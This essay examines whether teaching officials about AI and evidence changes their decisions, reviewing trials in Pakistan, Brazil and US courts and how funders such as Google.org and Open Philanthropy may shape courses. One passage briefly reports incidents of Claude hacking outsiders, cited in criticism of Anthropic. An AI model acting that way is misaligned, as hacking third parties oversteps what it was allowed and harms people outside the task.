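Training should let more people take part in decisions about AI, because groups need to understand a safety report to challenge it. But once courses are widely available, officials may start to expect technical fluency from everyone who wants a hearing. That could exclude people without it, who may be the ones AI affects most.

Suppose 12 groups want to speak at a hearing on software that decides benefit claims, and only four have technical staff. Training raises the number that can discuss the software in technical terms to eight. If the committee will hear any affected group, the four newly trained groups give better evidence and no group loses its chance to speak. If the committee now decides to hear only groups that can discuss the software in technical terms, it turns four away. Those four would probably be the poorest, and a claimants'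 group could easily be one of them. The training would be useful in both cases, and the harm would come from the committee's new rule.

Some questions do require technical knowledge. Anthropic expects its evaluators to be experts in assessing frontier models and in how evaluations go wrong, and this is reasonable, since a reviewer without that knowledge might accept a bad test. But many important questions about AI policy do not require it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose four that anyone can ask about a rule:

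- Who is affected?
- What harm does somebody track?
- Where can a person complain?
- Who has the authority to correct it?

Gaikwad and colleagues applied these questions to North Carolina's use of AI. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 governance documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but the same document says that it creates no enforceable right. Residents therefore have no way to insist on being told, even if they have taken AI courses such as BlueDot's. A claimants' group with no technical staff could have found this gap by reading the document.

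Critics can also make progress using only public records, without testing a model. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic over its computing deals, its weakened safety commitments and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents of Claude hacking outsiders, which Anthropic later walked back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length, and according to Mowshowitz he accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the bill and one other matter better. Calvin was already well known to Amodei, who praised his earlier work. A lesser-known group, such as a small one in Lusaka or Jakarta, might not have received a reply.

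Gaikwad and colleagues cite research showing that most efforts to involve the public in AI policy only inform or consult people, without giving them a share in the decision. They also suggest comparing the people a policy document names as affected with the people who sit on the committee, testify or draft the text. Making this comparison before and after a training programme would be an easy way to test whether training widens participation, but nobody seems to have done it. If a programme worked, more of the affected groups should appear on the witness list, and groups that took no course should not disappear from it.

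Until somebody does this, sharing technical help seems wiser than expecting every group to develop its own expertise. Okolo and Raji propose regional centres of AI expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. A centre with three or four people who can interpret an evaluation could answer questions from dozens of unions, newspapers and campaign groups in their own languages. A benefits campaigner could then testify about what happened to her members, and phone the centre for help if an official cited a test score in reply.

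## Does teaching policymakers change what they decide?

Several research teams have tested whether teaching officials changes what they decide, though most taught subjects other than AI, such as statistics or tax collection. The teams chose whom to teach by lottery, because officials who volunteer for a course on evidence probably care more about evidence than their colleagues do and might have decided differently even without it. Nobody seems to have tested whether training brings more of the affected groups into AI hearings.

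### A book lottery in Pakistan

The most striking result comes from an academy that trains Pakistan's new senior officials. Each year, about 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the exam win places. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) calls them deputy ministers, but they were new civil servants, aged about 27 on average.

In October 2020 each official chose between two books. *Mastering 'Metrics* introduces econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to work out whether one thing causes another. *Mindsight*, a self-help book, served as the placebo. A lottery then decided which book each official got. The chance of getting the econometrics book was 60% for those who had chosen it and 15% for those who had chosen the self-help book.

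Because of these unequal odds, a straight comparison of the two groups would mislead. Suppose 100 officials asked for each book. On average 75 would get econometrics, and 60 of them (80%) would have wanted it. Of the 125 with the self-help book, only 40 (32%) would have wanted econometrics. Any difference between the groups could then come from the course or from the kind of person who asks for such a course. So the researchers in effect compared officials who had made the same choice, among whom only luck decided who got which book:

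Y = α + βT + γC + (other characteristics) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as an exam score. T is 1 for officials who got the econometrics book and 0 for the rest, and C is 1 for those who had asked for that book. β is the effect of the training.

After reading the book, each official wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising it and one applying it to their job. The grades went on their permanent record, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. In March 2021 the officials watched a lecture by an author of their book, heard the winners present and discussed what they had learned. The self-help group did all of this too, so prizes and attention cannot explain a difference between the groups.

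About six months after the books went out, the officials faced a choice that real officials of their rank had to make at the time. They could fund either a deworming programme or computer labs in the schools of a small town. The instructions recommended the computer labs. Each official first estimated how much deworming raises children's earnings 20 years later, then chose. They then read a short summary of a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who gets a treatment. The trial estimated the gain in hourly earnings at 13%. The officials then chose again.

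Among trained officials, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. It rose only among those whose first estimate was below 13%. This is reassuring, because officials who had expected a larger benefit had no new reason to prefer deworming. The self-help group hardly changed their estimates, and a few moved them away from the evidence.

The trained officials also did better in the academy's regular exams, by about 0.5 standard deviations in public policy and 0.8 in research methods. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.8 moves an average official past about 79% of the untrained group. But the research methods exam covered hypothesis testing and regression, so the training was in effect extra preparation for it.

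Before they saw the deworming study, trained officials said they would spend about 757,000 rupees more public money on a randomised trial than the self-help group, which averaged 225,000. For data that showed only a correlation, they offered about half as much as the self-help group. The officials entered these amounts on a form and did not have to pay them. After both groups read the study summary, the self-help group's figure for a randomised trial rose to about 929,000 rupees. The gap between the groups grew to about 1.4 million rupees, but fell from more than 300% of the self-help group's figure to about 150%.

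### How much of this should we believe?

The officials may simply have known what the researchers hoped to see. Mehmood and colleagues reply that the instructions recommended the other project, computers. But the trained officials had written graded essays on a book that presents randomised trials as the ideal, and the people who ran that course then showed them a randomised trial. The officials had also passed an exam that almost 99% of candidates fail, so one sentence in favour of computers would not have hidden the expected answer from them.

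The 2021 draft is also inconsistent about how many people dropped out. It reports "essentially no attrition" in one place and "roughly ten percent" in another. Its table on dropouts starts with 213 officials, but the results on attitudes use 190 (11% fewer) and the results on spending use 180 (15% fewer). The same table puts dropout from the later survey at about 6%, which would have left 200 people instead of 180.

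Dropouts matter if they were the people the training had failed to persuade. Suppose 90 trained officials answered the question about deworming, 72 of them (80%) chose it, and another 16 officials didn't answer. Even if all 16 would have refused it, the share choosing deworming would still be 72 out of 106, or 68%. Missing officials therefore can't account for most of a rise from 40% to 80%. They could easily account for some of the smaller effects, such as a 15-point gain in the share who could say why a randomised trial makes a fair comparison, which was already weak evidence.

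Better evidence comes from the officials' later work. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), a set of conference slides, reports on the budget recommendations the officials made as part of their normal duties about a year after the training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend money for the policy backed by trial evidence, and the amount they recommended tripled. Their recommendations on two policies for which they had seen no such evidence did not change.

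Making a recommendation to the finance ministry takes an official more thought than ticking a box on a survey, which makes it much harder to attribute the whole effect to a wish to please the researchers, though a recommendation is still not a budget decision. The researchers also didn't describe their hypotheses in a public registry until December 2022, more than a year after the training ended and 16 months after the first draft became public (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*). Registering a study prevents researchers from picking the results that look best only if they register it before seeing the results.

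The officials in the study were at the beginning of their careers. The economist Markus Goldstein says the opposite in the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, where he describes them as "definitely not at the beginning of their careers" and treats the study as an argument for continuing education. A 27-year-old official whose next posting depends partly on her grades has good reason to take a course seriously, and few public positions to defend. A committee chair with a 20-year voting record may be much harder to teach.

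### The tax officers

Officials who have learned to respect evidence may also come to trust weak evidence. The deworming experiment couldn't test this because the only study the officials read was a randomised trial, but a second experiment by the same team could.

The experiment involved 230 heads of local tax units in Pakistan. Half took the econometrics training and half took a placebo course. Each officer also got a one-page handout about a study linking reminder letters to higher tax collection. In each group, half the officers read about a randomised trial and half read about a study that showed only a correlation. If the training teaches people to tell strong evidence from weak, trained officers should send more letters after reading about the trial than after reading about the correlation, while untrained officers should treat the two alike. If it only teaches respect for numbers,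 trained officers should send more letters than untrained officers in both cases.

The design is also attractive because the researchers planned to count the letters each officer sent and the tax each unit collected, neither of which depends on survey answers. But they had 230 officers instead of the planned 300, which left fewer than 60 in each of the four combinations, so they could detect only a fairly large difference.

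By January 2023 the researchers had collected the data but not yet analysed it. No results seem to have appeared since, nor any journal version or independent replication of the first experiment. Mehmood's own list of papers did not include the econometrics study in June 2026. Papers go unpublished for many reasons, but a very large effect in one year's intake at one academy needs a second test before anyone bases a training programme on it.

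### Forty-five minutes with Brazilian mayors

Officials can also respond to evidence after very little training. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with an association of Brazilian municipalities to study 1,818 mayors who attended its 2016 convention. They invited 881 of these mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained what an impact evaluation is and described trials in which reminder letters to taxpayers increased payment. Mayors left with a printed summary.

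Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to come, so comparing them with the absentees would repeat the problem that lotteries are meant to solve. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and scaled up the difference:

effect of attending = (adoption if invited − adoption if not invited) ÷ share of invited mayors who attended

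This method works as long as the invitation itself had no effect on the mayors who stayed away. The researchers estimated that attending raised use of the letters by 10 percentage points, which implies a gap of nearly 4 points between the invited and the rest (0.038 ÷ 0.379 ≈ 0.10). Without the session, 32% of municipalities used the letters when the researchers asked their officials 15 to 24 months later. About 334 mayors attended, so the session probably led about 33 more municipalities to send the letters.

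That is a real change in policy, more than a year after a presentation that took less than an hour of each mayor's time. It was also a very easy case, because reminder letters are cheap, the mayors trusted the organisation backing the presenter, and nobody at the convention was campaigning against reminders. Hjort and colleagues admit that some mayors may have acted because they learned that such letters exist, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the research did.

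In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues tested what kinds of evidence officials find convincing. Each official estimated the effect of a programme for young children and could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to see the result of a real study. On average, they offered tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further if the study was large. However, they gave the same weight to studies from the United States as to studies from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

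So these officials paid some attention to sample size, but less to whether a study's setting resembled their own. Judging that resemblance matters more for AI. A model that completes 90% of coding tasks in a tidy test environment may do much worse in a ministry's 30-year-old software, and testing it on ten times as many tasks in the same environment would not reveal this.

American research has also found officials willing to learn. Adam Zelizer ran a field experiment with about 75 state legislators, randomly choosing who got a briefing on a bill, and the briefed members were more likely to co-sponsor it. Co-sponsoring is public and can be politically risky, so it is a better measure than a survey answer, though the sample was small. Nathan Lee surveyed state and local officials and showed them expert findings on several policy disputes. Their opinions shifted towards the evidence even when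 it was awkward for their own party, but he measured only survey answers. Nozomi Nakajima found that education officials' changes in belief last when the findings come with a brief explanation of the research.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from the self-help group in Pakistan, who read a summary of a deworming trial and barely changed their decisions. That summary was a single paragraph that didn't explain how the study worked, and it came with advice to choose the other project, whereas Brazil's mayors had a presenter who began with the basics. Officials may not need months of econometrics to use a good study, and a few minutes on why it deserves trust may usually be enough. That would help legislatures, whose members can spare 45 minutes far more easily than four months.

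### What the experiments on AI measured

Far fewer experiments deal with AI itself. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to read further material and attend a webinar. They randomly assigned each office one of three kinds of email: one gave expert information about AI with a fact sheet, another told a story, and the third only described the think tank. Some emails presented AI as a matter of technological competition, and others as a matter of ethics.

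One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about the rivalry between the United States and China. The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on the material or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with a plain description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Offices responded equally to material about competition and material about ethics. Both expert information and stories raised engagement more in more professional legislatures, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

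These percentages are relative, so the absolute effects may be smaller than they sound. If 10% of offices had engaged with the plain email, 12.8% would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4% with a story. The difference between expert information and a story is small, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

A click is a very early step towards a decision. An aide who opens a fact sheet may close it after ten seconds, and the experiment did not test what anyone understood or follow how legislators voted. Schiff and Schiff's blog post *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* goes too far when it calls stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information, because the experiment showed only that they were at least as good at getting attention. Stories and expert information could have quite different effects once an office is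 paying attention. The story of one wrongful arrest shows that facial recognition can do harm, but not how often the software is wrong or whether newer versions do better. A sensible briefing might open with the arrest and then give the error rates.

*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), from the team that ran the Pakistani book lottery, comes closer to testing decisions about AI. The researchers used a lottery to place senior Pakistani officials in workshops on AI. The workshops made the officials more willing to adopt AI and affected how much funding they allocated to digitisation. A separate lottery placed some of them in what the researchers call AI fairness activism, which reduced both their willingness and the funding. Members of the public rating officials online gave higher marks to those who had attended the AI workshops, especially for their work on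 land disputes, and lower marks after the fairness sessions.

This appears to be the trial that Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered in October 2021 as *Training Policymakers in AI*. They planned to divide 300 officials equally among a workshop on AI's benefits, a workshop on its dangers and no training, with the workshops held over two days in November. The later paper describes two overlapping lotteries instead of three separate groups, so the design seems to have changed. The *Journal of Development Economics* has asked for a revised version. If the workshops took place as planned, they were held a year before ChatGPT was released, and the officials learned about a very different technology from the one officials must govern now.

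The result is still useful because officials' spending followed what their teachers had emphasised. Whether a government that wanted more digitisation got it could depend on which workshop its officials attended, and the result doesn't show which group spent the money better. Economics seminars for American judges also changed how they ruled, so the effect isn't limited to Pakistan or to AI. Whoever writes the syllabus has some influence over later decisions. If a trial measures only whether decisions change, propaganda that changes them will count as a success.

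### Training judges to use a chatbot

The largest recent trial of AI training for officials also took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash built JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani case law and statutes, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. One group got the assistant and training in how to use it. A second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third got only the general course. The training on JudgeGPT took six 90-minute lectures over three weeks, after court hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

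The two groups had the same tool but different courses, so the effect of the teaching can be separated from the effect of the software. Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those with the general course. According to the chat logs, they also asked fewer open-ended legal questions, where a false answer is hard to spot, and more often had it improve or summarise text, which a judge can easily check. An official who has learned where AI goes wrong and changes her habits accordingly has become more AI-literate.

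Courts with more of these judges also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%, and slightly fewer litigants appealed. This estimate is less secure than the one for usage, because the court records cover whole districts, while the lottery randomized individual judges. A falling appeal rate is also only a rough sign of quality, since some litigants may be unable to afford to appeal a bad ruling.

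This trial does not prove that AI courses improve AI laws. The judges spent nine hours learning to work with one assistant, JudgeGPT. They did not have to decide whether a frontier model was safe to release or whether to believe a developer's account of it, and the training would have prepared them poorly for either decision.

Two other studies also don't show whether teaching changes decisions. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* tested officials in Latin America and the Caribbean who took an online course in behavioural economics. They were randomly assigned to take a seven-question test before or after the course, and those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. If some people dropped out, those tested afterwards would have been the more persistent ones, but comparing the same people before and after gave a similar result. Higher test scores do not show that the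 officials went on to make better policy. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026), in *AI at the World Bank*, registered an experiment on how policymakers respond to evidence about AI's effect on productivity. Its main outcome was attitudes to AI. It ended in February 2024, and its results do not seem to be public.

Live demonstrations, in which officials watch an AI agent attempt a real task, may be the most obvious thing to test, but nobody seems to have published a trial of one.

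### Do lessons about worms and taxes carry over to AI?

The timing of the deworming experiment suits AI well. The officials studied methods in the winter and received the facts in May, just before they had to choose. Methods stay useful for years, so an official who learned in 2021 to ask what would have happened without the treatment can use the same reasoning in 2026 to ask an AI company what a novice could have done without its model. Facts about AI go out of date within months, so officials should receive them as close to the decision as possible. In the experiment, the facts alone made little difference to officials who had not studied the methods, much as a fresh test result made little difference to the untrained energy regulators in the earlier example.

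Other features apply less well to AI. Hjort and colleagues rightly count it as a success that mayors still believed in reminder letters up to two years after the session, since the letters presumably still worked. But an official who still believes what she heard about AI agents two years ago is badly misinformed. A course that produces firm and lasting beliefs about facts in AI could therefore do more harm than one that people soon forget.

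Changed minds can also be a poor measure of learning when experts disagree. The mayors heard one presenter with one message. If an equally credible expert had then argued the opposite, a sensible mayor might have ended up roughly where he started. A researcher looking for changed minds would have concluded that the session failed, even if the mayor now understood exactly what the two experts disagreed about. That understanding would be useful to a legislator who has to write an AI bill, but none of these experiments would have detected it.

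A single study can also persuade people too easily. Economists have argued for years about how much deworming raises earnings, and a careful official might have wanted to know what other trials had found before switching projects. The trained officials mostly moved towards the 13% figure without fully adopting it, which seems about right for one study. They also offered much less money for data that showed only a correlation, although the training did not change what they would pay for a senior official's advice. They could be selective about data on deworming, but policymakers who want to know whether AI will help criminals attack a power grid will not get a randomised trial in time. They must rely on test results, incident reports and the judgement of experts who disagree. If training taught them to dismiss any data that did not come from a randomised trial, they would have only the experts'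 conflicting judgements left.

A good course would probably make officials more responsive to AI test results, because officials in several countries have responded to evidence when somebody explained it. We can only guess whether they would respond to the right results and ignore the poor ones. The tax officers' experiment came closest to testing this.

### A trial that would help to settle it

A better trial would borrow from that experiment and from JudgeGPT. Half the participants would take an eight-hour course on reading AI evaluations. The others would spend eight hours learning to use chatbots at work, which is what most courses for civil servants teach. Some months later, half of each group would get a one-page brief with current test results, and the other half a brief with year-old results. Everyone would then decide the same cases, such as whether a regulator should shorten a repair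 deadline, or whether to accept an amendment that raises a capability threshold.

Some of the cases should contain bad evidence, such as a developer's own test with no account of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The right response is then to ask for more information, and an official who acts on the score alone would lose marks. Specialists who disagree about AI policy could write the answers together, because they can agree that a particular test does not support a law even if they disagree about whether the law is wise.

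Suppose the four groups decided this share of cases correctly:

| | Brief with year-old results | Brief with current results |
|---|---|---|
| Course on using chatbots | 30% | 40% |
| Course on reading evaluations | 35% | 65% |

The course on evaluations adds 5 points when officials have old results and 25 when they have current ones, so the course and current results together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. A government that got these invented scores should pay for both the course and regular testing, since either alone achieves little. If officials with the chatbot course and a current brief had scored 62%, the government could move most of its training budget to better briefs.

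A trial like this needs more people than any boot camp can supply. Detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in correct decisions, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 340 people, half in each group. Testing whether the course and the brief reinforce each other by 15 points takes about four times as many, or roughly 1,360. Half of them, 680 people, would need the course on evaluations. Stanford's boot camp teaches about 24 congressional staff a year, so it would need about 28 years to teach that many. Because colleagues talk to each other, it would be safer to assign whole offices to a course, which would raise the number further.

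The researchers should register their plan before the first lesson and account for everyone who drops out. They should also follow participants at work for a year, because people who answer correctly in an exercise may not apply what they learned during a busy week. Reviewers who don't know which course each aide took could read the questions the aides write for hearings. The researchers could also check whether the draft bills those aides work on specify how a test must be run. At six months, a second round of cases with newer models would show whether the course had taught a skill or only facts about the models of the time.

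Large training schemes for civil servants already have enough participants to test whether training changes decisions. A government that makes AI training compulsory, such as the United Arab Emirates, could randomly assign departments to take the course on evaluations in either spring or autumn. Everyone would still get a place, and the autumn departments would serve as the comparison group for six months.

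## Who pays for the teaching, and does that shape what is taught?

When the United Arab Emirates made AI training compulsory for its federal workforce, it used the Government AI Campus, which is free for public servants. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid to start the campus. Google.org gave another $5 million in June 2024, according to Tech.eu's *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training* (2024). By May 2026 the campus had trained 500,000 public servants, according to Apolitical (2026), though that count may include people who only visited the site. Google sells AI to governments, so it gains when officials learn to use AI and like it. That is a reason to look at what the lessons cover, though it doesn't make them wrong.

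### Where the money comes from

Google.org has paid for a lot of other teaching. In 2024 it announced $15 million in grants to two organizations that train American public-sector workers (Dahut, 2024, *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce*). The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that develops federal leaders, got $10 million for a Center for Federal AI, which leaves $5 million for InnovateUS. Dahut runs Google Public Sector, the part of the company that sells to government, and announced the grants at its summit. A separate $30 million scheme helps governments use AI in public services and includes free technical support from Google's experts (*Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*).

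The Rockefeller Foundation does not sell AI. It says its AI investments total more than $18 million, but that includes projects such as finding lead water pipes in American cities.

Some governments run their own training. Singapore has enrolled more than 60% of its officers in a data and AI course since 2019, and Britain planned to train 400,000 civil servants in 2025, Apolitical reports. Universities also teach officials, sometimes with company funding. *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, notes that Google and Microsoft back Stanford HAI, which runs the boot camp for congressional staff. Such backing may make organisers less likely to invite a company's harshest critics, even though it doesn't give the company control of the courses.

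The Horizon Fellowship depends on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, started it as a trial and spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* draws on tax filings for 2022 to 2024 and lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon. The largest, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main donors. Nearly 59% of the money came through four organisations, including Vanguard Charitable, that mostly pass on money for donors whom the list doesn't name.

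AI developers reach congressional staff mainly through briefings and visits. In June 2026 a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, and some of the aides worked for members leading on AI legislation. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes similar tours of AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz belong to the group that paid.

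### How can a truthful course be slanted?

Suppose a government has tried 20 AI projects, of which 8 saved money and 12 failed. A teacher paid by an AI company describes four of the successes, and a teacher whose funder worries about AI describes four of the failures. Both teachers are accurate, but the first class will probably overestimate how often such projects work, and the second will probably underestimate it.

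The choice of topics can mislead in the same way, because students will reasonably assume that a course covers what matters most. A day on writing prompts leaves no time to ask whether the ministry should buy the tool or how it would switch to another supplier. Similarly, a day on AI escaping human control leaves no time to discuss software that wrongly rejects benefit claims.

Funders and organisers also influence who speaks. In February 2024 Representative Ro Khanna held a closed meeting with academics about AI's effects on workers, schools and elections. The Tech Transparency Project found that people with ties to technology companies dominated the meeting. A former Google employee may know more from having worked there and still be independent, but a group of such people will probably share some blind spots.

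Recruitment can skew the mix of opinions in a class even if nobody asks applicants for their views. Suppose one in five qualified technologists thinks the government should prioritize extreme risks from AI. If news of a fellowship spreads mostly through its funder's contacts, perhaps three in five applicants will think so. A class of 20 would then include about 12 people with that view instead of four. Similarly, a company that advertises a course to its own customers would get an unusually enthusiastic class.

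A fellow on a one-year contract also has to think about her next job. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the institute to donors, reports that all the Horizon fellows who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Some possible employers depend on the same funder. Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that the funder had hired the think tank's co-founder in July 2026 to oversee its work on US AI policy and government relations. A fellow who hopes for a similar career may hesitate to call the funder's favourite policy a mistake. An aide who hopes to join Google or Anthropic, at a salary Congress can't match, has just as much reason to avoid criticising the company.

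### Two weeks of economics for judges

Nobody seems to have measured how funding affects AI courses, but researchers have studied a similar case. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started an economics course for US federal judges. Business foundations and corporations paid much of the cost. Manne asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, emphasising what the course could mean for antitrust law, and all eleven paid. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) followed the judges' later decisions.

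The course covered all expenses at a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families. But they had to work six days a week for three weeks in the early classes, and later classes lasted at least two weeks. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of presidents from both parties and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court.

The whole course was within mainstream economics, and Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservatives. But a former director recalled that the liberal Paul Samuelson usually lectured on personal investment, and that Orley Ashenfelter lectured on using the weather to predict wine prices. George Priest, who also taught there, said Manne kept the liberals to unfamiliar topics. The list of teachers was therefore more balanced than the teaching on regulation.

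Judges chose for themselves whether to attend, so Ash and colleagues compared them by when they went. Places went to whoever applied first, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for a later session. If one judge attended in 1980 and a colleague on the same court attended in 1984, the researchers could compare how their decisions changed in between. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so the two should have had similar cases. In simplified form:

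Y = (the judge's usual tendency) + (court and year) + γ × Post + (other characteristics) + ε

Y is a decision, such as a vote against a regulator. Post is 0 before the judge attends the course and 1 afterwards, and γ is the course's effect.

After the course, appeal judges voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but smaller and statistically uncertain for drug offences. Ash and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects the influence of teachers such as Milton Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. The course barely covered criminal law, so judges seem to have applied what they learned to other subjects.

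Appeal judges also used more economic language in their opinions, but no more statistical language, and possibly less. They had learned the school's way of thinking about costs and incentives better than its methods for checking claims.

These estimates are less secure than results from a lottery. In most versions of the analysis, votes against the agencies were already changing in the three years before judges attended. That pattern disappears after reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues admit that they can't rule out judges attending because their views were already shifting. An appendix table also puts the average rate of votes against these agencies at 87%, which leaves room for a rise of only 13 percentage points. The judges who attended may have started below that average, or the table may be mislabelled.

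The most quotable figure is also the weakest. Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could explain 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s:

(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 10%

The course's estimated effect on conservative votes in economic cases is 0.05, the share of appeal judges who attended is 0.4, and the total rise is 0.2. But the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect could easily be zero. The result on regulators is stronger evidence that the course mattered.

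Whether the judges ruled better is a separate question. Someone who thought in 1976 that regulators had too much power might welcome every result in the paper. In an earlier study, Baye and Wright found that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with this kind of training.

### How far does this apply to AI courses?

Because federal judges serve for life, a course with as few as 19 judges in a class could reach nearly half of them in about two decades, and those judges would go on deciding cases for years. Stanford's classes for congressional staff are slightly larger, but staff change jobs often and do not vote on bills. They also hear from rival lobbyists every week, so the three-day course in California is a smaller share of their education in AI than the two-week course in Florida was of a judge's education in economics.

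Economics also gave judges a method they could apply to almost any case. A course on using a chatbot to summarise documents offers no such method, and will probably have little effect on what an official thinks about liability. Courses on AI policy, whether their funders fear regulation or catastrophe, are more like Manne's because they teach people which consequences to look for.

The effect on judges' language was largest before 1987, when economic analysis of law was still new to many of them. AI policy is new to many officials now, so the first framework they learn may have an unusually large influence.

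### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, called the influence covert and noted the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics thought Open Philanthropy's network cared too much about long-term risks and too little about harms AI was already causing. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accuses the AI industry of inserting its staff into Congress to write its own rules, which he calls "a conflict of interest".

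Stretton's description fits Horizon only loosely. Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, though it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and some Horizon fellows came from large AI companies. The description better fits a fellowship at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for its AI experts in Congress, including their salaries, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. AAAS said foundations, nonprofits and individual donors paid the rest.

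Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. Fellows and their host offices decide what to work on. He added that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' fiercest critics.

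These are good safeguards against a donor giving orders, but they do less to limit a donor's influence over recruitment and careers. A donor who thinks that Washington neglects extreme risks can pay for more people who are likely to agree. Still, not all the early fellows worked on such risks. One helped run a federal programme of free Covid tests, and others worked on auditing AI tools for fairness. The critics showed that the funder had an opportunity to influence policy, but not that any bill changed because of a fellow.

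Horizon has since grown. It takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). It gives money to similar programmes, including $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. An office that takes one fellow from each of the three may think it has three independent sources of advice, even though Horizon partly funds the other two.

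Conservatives now have their own programme. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff in AI policy and helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

Much of the contest for political influence is also now public. Political committees linked to Public First, which sides with Anthropic against investors in OpenAI, had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A fellow's salary is tiny by comparison, but few voters will ever know who paid the person who wrote a senator's briefing, whereas they can see an advertisement and discount it.

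### Which remedies would help?

Disclosing who pays is the easiest remedy, but it protects students less than one might expect. Newspapers reported on Manne's corporate donors in 1980, but judges kept applying. Ash and colleagues cite a theory of how even a sceptical listener can be swayed. Suppose an official thinks 30% of new models are dangerous and will support a ban on any model that is at least 50% likely to be dangerous. A safety group chooses a test that flags every dangerous model and three in seven of the safe ones, and it reports every result honestly. Out of 100 models, the test flags 60, of which 30 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. The official supports banning all 60, even though she knows who chose the test and how it works. A company could choose a test that errs in the other direction.

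Disclosure helps outsiders more. Journalists found out about the trips to AI companies because House and Senate staff have to declare them. Congress could require a similar declaration for fellows, naming the original donors as well as the organisation that passed on their money.

Mixed funding is often less safe than it sounds. The five companies that supported the AAAS fellowship compete with each other, but all sell AI or the equipment to run it, so on many questions about regulation they are effectively one donor. Money from both a company and its critics would be a better mixture, though each side could object to the topics it dislikes, leaving the course to cover only what neither minds.

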